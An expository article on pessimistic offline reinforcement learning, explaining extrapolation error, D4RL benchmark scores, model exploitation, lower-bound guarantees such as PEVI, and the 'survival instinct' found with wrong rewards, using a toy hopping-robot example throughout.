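# Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning: MOPO, MOReL and the trade-off between robustness and exploration

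## Learning from a fixed dataset, and why ordinary reinforcement learning fails at it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible over time. The agent normally learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning (called batch reinforcement learning in older papers), the agent must instead learn only from a fixed dataset of past interactions, which a person or another controller produced.

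Offline reinforcement learning is appealing where trial and error is dangerous and slow, as with patients or heavy machinery, and records of past treatment or operation already exist. In the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) named healthcare, education and robotics as fields that could benefit, but added that the algorithms of the time made this difficult. A larger dataset alone does not remove the difficulty. An algorithm that learns to control a simulated robot from a million steps of its own practice can fail when trained on a million steps collected by another agent, even an expert. The cause is a particular kind of estimation error, and pessimism is the standard safeguard against it in offline methods.

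### The basic terms, with a hopping robot

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. At every time step, the simulator provides a state s (the robot's height, joint angles and velocities), the agent chooses an action a (the torque to apply at each joint), and the simulator returns the next state s′ and a reward r, which is larger for faster forward movement. This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′|s,a) of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

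A policy π is a rule for choosing the action in each state. Its quality is the discounted return it earns, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Many algorithms work through a Q-function. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on; for Hopper, it is the total reward to expect from pushing off this hard out of this crouch and then hopping on as usual. The return from here equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state, so correct Q-values have to agree with each other from one step to the next. That gives the training target, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

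r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s,a) slightly towards this target. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. The transition supplies r and s′, but the next action, π(s′), comes from the policy being trained, and the dataset may not contain it.

When there are only a few possible actions, π(s′) can be the action with the highest Q-value. Hopper's torques vary continuously, so no program can check them all. Algorithms such as Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) therefore use two neural networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor is the policy, which training shifts towards the actions with the highest estimated Q-values. DDPG is also off-policy. Its target doesn't depend on how the data were collected, so it keeps its experience in a replay buffer and learns from old transitions as well as new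 ones. In principle, it should therefore be able to learn from data from any source.

The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that collected the dataset. Coverage is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. States or actions that are rare in or absent from the dataset are out-of-distribution. The simplest use of such data is behavioural cloning, which ignores the rewards and trains a network to copy the recorded actions.

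Model-based methods first train a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. Starting from a recorded state, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and the two steps repeat. This simulated sequence is called a rollout, and the policy can train on rollouts without interacting with the real environment. An ensemble is several such models (or several critics) trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, so the spread among them is a rough sign of uncertainty.

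### D4RL and its scores

Offline algorithms need common datasets if anyone is to compare them, and most papers since 2020 have used D4RL. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, paired each dataset with a simulator: the algorithm trains on the dataset alone, and researchers then run the finished policy in the simulator to see what it earns. The datasets that matter most for the methods below come from Hopper and two other simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and are of four kinds:

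- random: a million steps from a policy with random, untrained weights;
- medium: a million steps from a policy that soft actor-critic (SAC, another off-policy actor-critic algorithm) had trained online, but only part of the way;
- medium-replay: everything in the replay buffer of a training run up to the point where the policy reached the medium level, which comes to about 201,000 steps for Hopper and 101,000 for HalfCheetah;
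- medium-expert: expert demonstrations and weaker data in equal amounts, two million steps in all.

A medium dataset is large but narrow, because a single policy produced it. A medium-replay dataset is much smaller but contains data from many successive policies, most of them poor. Fu and colleagues expected methods that keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy to perform poorly on datasets with bad trajectories.

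They also introduced the normalised score that nearly all later papers report:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

Scores are normalised so that a policy acting at random gets 0 and an expert, which in these domains is a SAC agent, gets 100. On Hopper, the expert's return is 3,234, and a policy that earns 924 gets a normalised score of 29. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the two reference values for each robot are the same for every dataset. A Hopper policy that scores 50 after learning from random data therefore earns the same return as one that scores 50 after learning from medium data.

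Scores from different versions of a dataset are not comparable. The D4RL walker data exist as v0, v1 and v2, and v2 corrected the performance of the Hopper data, among other repairs. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) attributes some of the conflicting results in the literature to version differences, since most papers used v0, some used v2, and not all were clear about which. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the original Decision Transformer paper compared its own v2 scores with a rival method's v0 scores. MOPO was first published with v0 scores, so *VIPO* (2025) compares itself with a later rerun of MOPO on v2. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that papers still copy scores across versions. It also found that the same algorithms can rank in sharply different orders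 on different benchmark subsets of the usual size.

D4RL is still the default benchmark in 2026, although nobody maintains the software it runs on. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) regenerated D4RL's navigation and manipulation tasks on current software. The new data differ from the old, and two of the six algorithms they tried score higher on the regenerated ant-maze tasks than on the originals. Their walker datasets are new rather than regenerated and use stronger experts (by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d), so a score of 100 on them represents a higher return than a score of 100 in D4RL.

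### How one wrong guess spreads

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the central failure extrapolation error, which is error in the estimated value of state-action pairs that the dataset does not cover. It enters the target through the policy's next action, π(s′), the one part that the data do not supply. The critic outputs a value for that action even when the dataset has no example of it in state s′, because a network returns a number for any input.

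A toy version of Hopper with three states (crouch, flight and landing) illustrates the consequences. In the crouch, the robot can sit down, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, or push off gently, which gives 1 and leads to flight. In flight, a gentle movement gives 1 and leads to landing. At landing, another gentle movement gives 1 and ends the episode. The dataset contains all of these actions. At landing, the robot can also push hard, which makes it fall, gives 0 and ends the episode, but the dataset has no example of this. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the critic's estimate for the hard push is 4.

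The target for the gentle movement in flight depends on the value of the best action at landing. The true values there are 1 for gentle and 0 for hard, but the critic's estimates are 1 and 4, so the maximum is 4. The target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, while the correct figure, with gentle movements to the end, is 1.9. One step further back, the target for pushing off from the crouch becomes 1 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 5.14 instead of 2.71.

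| State and action | In the dataset? | True value, recorded actions afterwards | Learned value | True value, learned policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, hard push | no | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Landing, gentle | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flight, gentle | yes | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Crouch, gentle push-off | yes | 2.71 | 5.14 | 1.9 |
| Crouch, sit down | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best action in the crouch is to sit down, which earns 3. The learned policy pushes off instead because it estimates that doing so will earn 5.14, but it then falls at landing and earns 1.9. The agent chooses wrongly in the crouch even though the dataset covers both actions there, because its choice depends on a guess about a state two steps away.

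If the critic had instead valued the hard push at −4, the algorithm would have picked the gentle movement, and the error would have done no harm. Suppose the critic is equally likely to guess 4 or −4. The maximum is then 4 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 2.5, although the best action is worth only 1. Selecting the highest value therefore turns errors that average zero into a consistent overestimate.

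Fujimoto and colleagues write the spread of the error as an equation. Let ε(s,a) be the true value of a state-action pair under the policy minus the value computed from the dataset. Then

ε(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) γ ε(s′,π(s′)) + Σ [p(s′|s,a) − p_B(s′|s,a)] × [r + γQ_B(s′,π(s′))]

where both sums run over next states s′, and p_B and Q_B are the transition probabilities and values that the dataset implies. The second sum is new error, which arises wherever the dataset misrepresents what an action leads to. The first is inherited error, passed back from the following state with a discount. In the toy case ε is −4 for the hard push at landing, −3.6 in flight and −3.24 in the crouch, which is the difference between the last two columns of the table.

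In a lookup table, the error would stop growing at this point, because the entry for the hard push stays at 4 when no transition in the dataset updates it. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that Q-learning (the algorithm with the maximum in its target) on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values for an altered decision process, where every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value estimate.

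A neural network computes all its values from the same weights rather than storing them as separate entries, so raising one tends to raise others. Suppose that whenever training raises the value of the gentle movement in flight, the network's output for the unrecorded hard push ends up 20% above that value. The estimate for the hard push then rises from 4 to 5.5, 7.2, 8.9 and so on without limit, although no policy can earn more than 3 in this task. Real networks do not necessarily behave this way, but DDPG's did.

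Methods that don't use neural networks are also at risk. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which an older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, learns a bad policy from perfect demonstrations. The optimal behaviour alternates between the two actions, so each action appears once in the data, in a different state. The method applies each action's value to the state where that action was never tried, and as a result it always chooses the same action.

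### Three experiments on Hopper

To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG agents on Hopper using only data collected by another agent, called the behavioural agent. In every experiment, the two agents started from separate random weights. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds and tested the agents every 5,000 steps over ten episodes.

The first experiment, "final buffer", aimed at good coverage. The behavioural agent trained for a million steps with large Gaussian noise added to its actions (a standard deviation of 0.5, by the usual reading of the paper's notation), and the second agent then learned from all the recorded data. In the second experiment, "concurrent", both agents trained together for a million steps. The behavioural agent acted with milder noise, and both agents learned from a single buffer of all its transitions as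 it filled. They used the same algorithm and data, but they had different starting weights and only the behavioural agent acted. In the third experiment, "imitation", a fully trained DDPG agent collected a million steps of expert behaviour.

The second agent did significantly worse than the behavioural agent in all three experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues stress the concurrent result, because the gap was large in every trial even though both agents had learned from identical transitions. They conclude that the difference between the states the two initial policies would visit is enough to cause extrapolation error.

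They also compared the critics' estimates with actual returns, which they measured by sampling 100 state-action pairs from the buffer and running the current policy from each to the end of the episode. The behavioural agent's estimates stayed stable, but the second agent's were unstable or diverged in all three experiments. The mechanism is easiest to see in the imitation run, where a learner given only expert data soon began to take actions that no expert had taken, because its critic gave them higher values, and its value estimates then diverged.

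Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three causes.

The toy example is a case of missing data. When the dataset has no pairs similar to a given state-action pair, the estimate for that pair can be wrong by any amount.

Model bias arises when the environment is partly random and the algorithm treats the dataset's finite sample of each action's outcomes as the truth. Despite its name, the term does not refer to a learned dynamics model. If a certain push makes Hopper fall one time in ten and occurs three times in the data, there is about a 73% chance that the data contain no falls from that push.

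Training mismatch arises even with enough data. Training samples transitions uniformly from the dataset, so the critic becomes accurate for states and actions that were common under the behaviour policy and may stay inaccurate for those that will be common under the new policy. Giving more weight to the transitions that the new policy would produce helps only if the dataset contains them.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) confirmed the result on nine Atari games in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, using ten million transitions per game from one partly trained agent. Standard algorithms mostly did worse than the noisy agent that had gathered the data, and drops in performance coincided with diverging value estimates. Earlier that year, Agarwal and colleagues had reported the opposite, that standard algorithms do well offline on Atari. Their dataset covered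 an agent's whole training history, with fifty million transitions from a long series of changing policies. This greater diversity seems to explain the disagreement.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games and found the same gap, which it calls the tandem effect. The active and passive learners gave similar values to the actions the active one usually took, but their values for other actions agreed less. After 100 million steps, the two would have chosen different actions in more than 75% of states. Strong and growing overestimates appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games, so runaway values are one form of the failure and perhaps not the most common. A passive learner can also fail without them, by misjudging which action is best when it never sees the consequences of most actions.

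The D4RL results put figures on the problem. Fu and colleagues ran SAC offline, with no safeguard, next to behavioural cloning. On Hopper's medium data SAC scored 0.8 and cloning 29.0, while SAC with online practice sets the 100 of the scale. HalfCheetah shows the same thing across all four kinds of data:

| HalfCheetah dataset | Steps | Behavioural cloning | SAC offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 30.5 |
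| medium | 1,000,000 | 36.1 | −4.3 |
| medium-replay | 101,000 | 38.4 | −2.4 |
| medium-expert | 2,000,000 | 35.8 | 1.8 |

On three of the four datasets, SAC, which uses the rewards, does about as well as random movement and far worse than an algorithm that only copies the data. On the random dataset, SAC does better, scoring 30.5, while copying a random policy is useless. A plausible explanation for SAC's score is that random behaviour scatters its actions widely, so the critic has to extrapolate less. Two small tasks in the paper by Fujimoto and colleagues support this. Plain DDPG learned to swing up a pendulum and to reach with a two-jointed arm from just 5,000 random steps, which are enough to cover problems of that size. Whether ordinary off-policy learning works offline therefore depends heavily on coverage. Random data stop providing it once a task is complicated enough that random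 behaviour never reaches the interesting states, as in Hopper, where a robot moving at random falls over almost at once.

### Model exploitation

Learning a dynamics model first only moves the problem to the model. The policy now trains on predicted transitions, and the model, like a critic, produces outputs even for actions absent from its training data. The result is model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in the model by using the model's errors.

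In the toy example, suppose the learned model predicts that the hard push at landing earns a reward of 1 and puts the robot back in the crouch. In model rollouts, the robot can then cycle through the three states forever, collecting 1 at each step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The policy's real return is still 1.9, because the real robot falls. This time the critic's estimates may be exactly right for the learned model, and the error is in the model itself.

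Training a policy in a learned model favors overestimates, as the maximum did above. The model may be accurate for nearly every action, but training searches for the policy with the highest predicted return, and a policy that exploits an overestimate scores higher than those whose returns are predicted accurately. A stronger search finds more of these errors. The model's average accuracy on the recorded data is therefore a poor guide to how far the policy can be trusted, because the policy can reach states and choose actions unlike those in the data.

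Longer rollouts make this worse, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. If a rollout has a 2% chance at each step of drifting into states that the real robot could never be in, about 64% of rollouts will have done so after 50 steps, and their later predictions build on those errors. A model does have advantages over a critic alone, because its predictions can be checked one step at a time against recorded transitions, and disagreement within an ensemble of models gives some warning of where the predictions are unreliable. Several of the methods below depend on that warning.

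### Why the same errors do less harm online

Extrapolation error also occurs in ordinary online learning, yet DDPG still learns to hop. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that if the critic overestimates the value of an untried action, the policy takes that action, the real outcome enters the buffer, and the next updates lower the estimate. Overestimates can even be useful online because they draw the agent to unfamiliar parts of the environment, and some exploration methods deliberately add a bonus to produce this effect.

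In the toy example, an online agent would push hard at landing once, fall, and record a reward of 0. The critic's estimate of 4 would drop towards 0, the value in flight would return to 1.9 and that of the push-off to 2.71, and in the crouch the robot would then sit down and take its 3. The two agents in the concurrent experiment differed only in whether their own errors were corrected. When the behavioural agent's critic overrated an action, the agent tried it and the result went into the shared buffer. Neither agent tried the actions that the second agent's critic overrated, and the corrections in the buffer were for the behavioural agent's errors. A fixed dataset provides no new corrections at all, so further training only spreads the same wrong estimate back to more states.

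## Pessimism: choosing by a lower bound on value

An offline algorithm can't collect new data to correct its estimation errors, so it has to allow for them in advance. Pessimism means lowering the estimated value of each policy, by more where there is less data, and choosing the policy whose lowered estimate is highest. The idea is easiest to see in a problem with a single decision.

### Two arms, one dataset

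A bandit problem is a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. The agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the dataset contains 100 pulls of arm 1, with an average reward of 0.5, and a single pull of arm 2, with a reward of 1. The agent must now commit to one arm.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the average of n independent rewards is likely to be from the true mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

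b = √(ln 40 / 2n)

with 95% probability. That gives 0.136 for 100 pulls and 1.358 for one pull.

| Arm | Pulls | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.358 | 2.358 |

A pessimist compares the lower bounds and picks arm 1, while an optimist compares the upper bounds and picks arm 2. A greedy agent compares the averages and also picks arm 2. The bounds for arm 2 lie outside the possible range of rewards because it has been pulled only once, but clipping them to 0 and 1 changes neither choice. More data could change the pessimist's choice. If five pulls of arm 2 all gave a reward of 1, its lower bound would rise to 0.393, which is high enough for the pessimist to switch.

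Online, an optimist would soon correct a wrong choice. Offline, the agent has to live with it.

The pessimist can still be wrong. If arm 2's true mean reward is 0.95, the pessimist loses 0.45 on every pull, and if it is 0.05, the optimist loses the same amount. One successful pull is also some evidence in favour of arm 2. Someone who initially considered all means between 0 and 1 equally likely would now expect a reward of 2/3 from arm 2 and choose it. The adaptive policies discussed later use this kind of Bayesian averaging. Arm 1 is therefore not obviously the better choice. The reason to choose it is that pessimism comes with a guarantee that the other two rules lack.

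### The guarantee in three lines

Take any arm c as a comparison, and suppose that every true mean lies inside its interval. (In the example, both intervals hold together with at least 90% probability.) Then:

1. true value of the chosen arm ≥ its lower bound, because the interval holds;
2. lower bound of the chosen arm ≥ lower bound of c, because the pessimist picked the highest;
3. lower bound of c ≥ true value of c − 2b_c, because the average can be too low by b_c and the pessimist subtracts another b_c.

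The pessimist's loss against c is therefore at most 2b_c, twice the uncertainty about c. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty about any other arm, including the chosen one. Xiao, Wu and colleagues regard the inequality as folklore in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) and could not find the first paper to contain it.

By the same reasoning, the greedy agent loses at most b_c plus the b of the arm it chose, and the optimist loses at most twice the b of the arm it chose. Both bounds depend on the uncertainty about the chosen arm, and both rules tend to choose arms with large uncertainty. In the example, the pessimist can lose at most 0.272 relative to arm 1. The optimist's bound is 2.72, which is uninformative because rewards never exceed 1.

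Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the guarantee to problems with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last of H steps. At each step h, it does the following:

- estimate the target for every state and action;
- subtract a penalty Γ_h(s,a), which must be at least as large as the error of that estimate;
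- cut the result off at 0 and at the highest return still possible;
- choose the action with the highest result, and pass its value back to the previous step.

A penalty qualifies if, with high probability, it exceeds the error for all states, actions and steps at once. Under that condition, Jin and colleagues prove that

V*(s₁) − V(s₁) ≤ 2 Σ E*[Γ_h(s_h,a_h)]

where V* is the value of the optimal policy from the starting state s₁, V is the value of the learned policy, and the sum runs over the H steps. The expectation E* is over the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit.

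The proof has the same three parts. The learned policy's true value is at least its estimated value, because no step's estimate is too high. In every state, the estimated value is at least the estimate for the optimal policy's action, because the algorithm chose the action with the highest estimate. The estimate for the optimal policy's action is at most 2Γ below the correct target. Applying the last two points at each step along the optimal policy's path and summing the shortfalls gives the right-hand side. The argument doesn't require the comparison policy to be optimal, so the bound holds against any policy, with the uncertainty summed along that policy's own path.

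The toy version of Hopper illustrates the bound. The critic's estimate of 4 for the unrecorded hard push at landing led the agent to pass up sitting down, which earns 3. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each recorded action and 5 for the hard push. At landing, the hard push is now worth 4 − 5 = −1 and the gentle movement 0.9. The value in flight becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.71, and pushing off from the crouch is worth 2.44. Sitting down is worth 2.9, so the robot sits down and earns 3. A penalty of 50 on the hard push would have led to the same choice, because the best policy never uses that push.

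A penalty of 2 would have been too small. The hard push would keep a value of 2, the value of pushing off would rise to 3.33, and the robot would fall as before. The guarantee therefore holds only if the penalty is large enough wherever the estimates are too high. A penalty that is too large does harm only on the path of the good policy, where it can make that policy look worse than a poor one.

Jin and colleagues give an explicit penalty for linear problems, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list of features φ(s,a):

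Γ(s,a) = β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Here, β is a scaling constant and Λ summarises which features occur in the data. In the simplest case, where each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty reduces to β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair occurs. This has almost the same form as the Hoeffding interval. The penalty is the bonus that online algorithms add to encourage exploration, with its sign reversed.

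Neural networks have no such formula, so practical methods use rough estimates of the error instead. MOPO's theorem and MOReL's bounds, both discussed below, adapt the same argument to learned dynamics models.

### Why covering one good policy is enough

Jin and colleagues split the loss of an offline algorithm into parts that explain what pessimism removes. One part, intrinsic uncertainty, is the estimation error along the optimal policy's path. No algorithm can avoid it, because the data may simply not show how good that policy is. Another part, spurious correlation, arises because the same data produce both the errors and the choice of policy. This is the overestimate from maximisation described earlier, and a sufficient penalty eliminates it. (The remaining part, optimisation error, is zero or less when the algorithm always takes the action with the highest estimate.)

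Earlier theory had dealt with spurious correlation by assuming that the dataset covered everything, usually by requiring that no policy visit any state-action pair far more often than it appeared in the dataset. To meet this condition, a Hopper dataset would have to include every way of falling over. With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, because the bound depends only on that policy's uncertainty.

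*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures this kind of coverage with a single number, C*. It is an upper bound, over all state-action pairs, on how often the optimal policy would visit a pair divided by how often that pair occurs in the data. Pure expert data give C* = 1. If one trajectory in 20 comes from the optimal policy, C* is at most 20, however bad the other 19 are. If the data lack a pair that the optimal policy would visit, C* is infinite.

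For a bandit with N recorded pulls, they prove that choosing by lower confidence bounds loses at most on the order of √(C*/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. N/C* is roughly the number of pulls of the best arm, so the loss is about what one would expect from those pulls alone. In problems with S states and many steps, the loss is on the order of √(SC*/N), multiplied by a factor that grows as the discount factor approaches 1. With nearly expert data, the loss falls faster, as 1/N, the same rate as behavioural cloning. A pessimistic algorithm can thus do about as well as imitation on expert data and still learn from mixed data, without anyone specifying which kind it has.

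The single-state case is an exception. When the best arm accounts for more than half of the pulls, the error from choosing the most-pulled arm shrinks exponentially with N, while the guarantee for the lower-bound rule still shrinks only as 1/√N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the lower-bound rule cannot be optimal for every C* unless it is given the range of C* in advance. If the data collector was competent, an arm's popularity is evidence of its quality, but the lower-bound rule ignores this evidence because it uses pull counts only to measure uncertainty.

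This weaker requirement is called partial coverage. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021), by Uehara and Sun, studies it for methods that learn a dynamics model. Every version of the guarantee is relative to the policies that the data cover. If all of those policies are bad, a pessimistic algorithm may return a bad policy and still satisfy its guarantee.

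### Is pessimism the best rule?

Jin and colleagues describe their algorithm as minimax optimal for linear problems, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. Minimax optimality means that no other algorithm has a better worst case. Xiao and colleagues dispute that this singles out pessimism. They consider bandits with k arms and study every rule of the form

choose the arm with the highest average + α/√n

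where n is the arm's number of pulls. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive α makes it optimistic.

They first prove that every algorithm has some problem on which it loses at least a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of pulls of the least-tried arm. They then prove that all rules of the form above, with α anywhere between the usual confidence bounds, stay within a logarithmic factor of that limit. Optimism is therefore about as good as pessimism in the worst case. The two-armed example suggests why. Arm 2 could be much better or much worse than arm 1, each rule is badly wrong in one of these cases, and the worst case includes both.

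Under a finer standard, an algorithm would have to do nearly as well on each problem as the best reasonable algorithm for that problem. Online bandit algorithms can meet a standard of this kind, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems with two arms each. A rule that leans slightly towards arm 1 does extremely well on one problem and acceptably on the other, and a rule that leans towards arm 2 does the reverse. No single rule can match the better of these two on both problems. On at least one of the problems, the ratio of its loss to the better rule's loss grows without limit as data accumulate. In their construction, the arms are worth 1 and 0 when both have equal numbers of pulls, so with plenty of data both losses are close to zero even though their ratio is large.

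What then favours pessimism is the kind of dataset that one expects to have. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good arm has many pulls. The optimistic rule needs many pulls of every arm worse than some good one, so that it can rule them all out, and this is a much stricter condition when there are many arms. Xiao and colleagues compare the two rules' loss bounds when a random set of m out of k arms has unlimited data and the rest have one pull each. The pessimistic bound is lower with probability at least

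1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

This is only 50% for two arms, but 99.6% for ten arms, five of them well sampled. Comparing bounds does not show which rule actually loses less, so they also ran simulations. With two arms, each rule won on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule beat both others quickly approached 100%.

They also constructed 100-armed examples that favored pessimism and others that favored optimism. Pessimism did better when the data came from a policy that mostly pulled the best or the tenth-best arm and occasionally tried the others. Optimism did better when the policy rarely pulled the good arms and sampled the rest evenly. Records made by doctors, drivers or partly trained robots are more likely to resemble the first case, since whoever produced them was trying to do well. Assuming that C* is small also restricts the data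 to something closer to the first case, because it excludes datasets in which the best arm is rarely pulled.

Xiao and colleagues also give a formal criterion that favors pessimism. They divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when it is already known which arm is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by any amount. The criterion nearly restates the 2b bound, and it discounts large losses exactly when the best arm has few data. Someone who cares most about discovering a neglected but excellent treatment would have no reason to adopt it. It is more reasonable for someone who has to deploy a policy without trying it out, and who can also use the lower bound as a floor on the chosen arm's value. With 95% probability, arm 1's value is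 at least 0.364, whereas one pull of arm 2 is too little data for a useful floor.

### Robustness to small samples and to a changed environment

People call a pessimistic policy robust, but the word has two meanings in this literature. The guarantees above concern robustness to sampling error, which arises because the dataset is finite. They assume that the policy will run in the same environment that produced the data, as Jin and colleagues state explicitly. A policy can also be robust to model mismatch, meaning it still works when the deployment environment differs from the one that produced the data.

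More data reduces only sampling error. If arm 1 had a million pulls instead of 100, its interval would shrink from ±0.136 to about ±0.001. If the machine might also pay up to 0.1 less after its next service, the lower bound would have to drop by a further 0.1, however many old pulls the dataset contained.

Pessimism and robustness to mismatch can also lead to different policies. Suppose the Hopper data include thousands of hops at top speed, right at the edge of balance. Uncertainty there is small, so a method that is pessimistic in the sense used so far will choose top speed. On a robot with a slightly heavier leg, the same gait may end in a fall. A policy that is robust to mismatch would hop more slowly, because it maximises its worst-case return over a set of environments near the original one.

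*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines both kinds of pessimism in what it calls a doubly pessimistic estimate. It estimates a model from the data, then values each policy pessimistically to account for both errors in that model and changes in the test environment. According to the paper, earlier general methods for offline learning, including those designed for changed environments, included only one of the two kinds. In *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, Zhang, Farhat and colleagues (2025) developed a version that needs no dynamics model. They argue that existing methods had to trade robustness to mismatch against the ability to handle large environments. They report improvements in both and analyze how much data the algorithm needs for one family of mismatches. MOPO and MOReL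 address sampling error, so their guarantees do not extend to a robot whose leg has changed.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism has a side effect that the guarantees do not cover. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that offline algorithms often learned good policies from wrong rewards. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets (version v2) and 15 robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Including tuning and a further set of safety tasks, they did about 16,000 training runs.

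The table gives normalised scores for ATAC, a model-free algorithm with provable pessimism. Each score is measured with the true reward and averaged over ten random seeds.

| Dataset | Recorded data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
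| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper's medium data, an agent trained to do as badly as possible scored 91.5, more than twice the score of the data it learned from. It stayed upright for an average of 998 out of 1,000 possible steps, while the recorded episodes averaged 457.

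Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". A pessimistic algorithm assigns very low values to anything outside the data, so the policy learns to remain, over the long run, in situations that the data cover. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that γ is 0.99, and that the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 forever once the robot leaves the data. Leaving the data is then worth −100. Even if the negated reward for hopping is −0.5 at every step, hopping forever is worth −50, so the robot keeps hopping. The algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the data.

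Behavioural cloning lacks this effect because it copies individual actions without regard to where they lead. Li and colleagues tested PEVI with the same three wrong rewards in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. PEVI reached the key each time, while cloning failed. The recorded trajectories that touched lava ended early, whereas an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the policy that survived longest also solved the task.

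The result therefore depends on the data as much as on the algorithm. As in the guarantees above, the dataset must cover a good policy. It must also have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, meaning that every policy that stays within the data and does well by the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible by the true one. Expert data qualify in the ideal case, because the only way to stay within them is to behave like the expert. Low-quality data can also qualify if bad behaviour ends episodes early. In Hopper's medium data, for example, longer episodes have almost proportionally higher scores.

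HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, because falling over does not end them. On its medium data, wrong rewards produced roughly the same scores as cloning. On medium-expert data, where an agent can survive by behaving well or badly, training on the negated reward lowered ATAC's score by about 50 points. The same problem appears in a milder form on Hopper's medium-replay data, which come from a mix of policies and so give an agent many ways to stay within the data. Wider coverage lets an algorithm find a better policy when the reward is correct, but it also lets a wrong reward do more damage.

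Parts of the experimental setup helped the algorithms score well. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues chose among up to four settings of the algorithm by measuring true performance in the simulator, which someone without the true reward could not do. They also deleted the transitions in which Hopper and Walker2d fall, so that falling led outside the data. This deletion explains part of the gap on Hopper's random data, where ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero reward. With the true reward and the falls deleted, it scored 18.8. On Hopper's medium data, the same check gave 88.1, which is still below the scores with wrong rewards, so the main finding stands.

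The deletion also makes the negative results harder to interpret. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains its critic to give low values to actions outside the data, fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on Walker2d's medium data when the reward was set to zero. It scored 2.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted, so the wrong reward probably didn't cause the drop.

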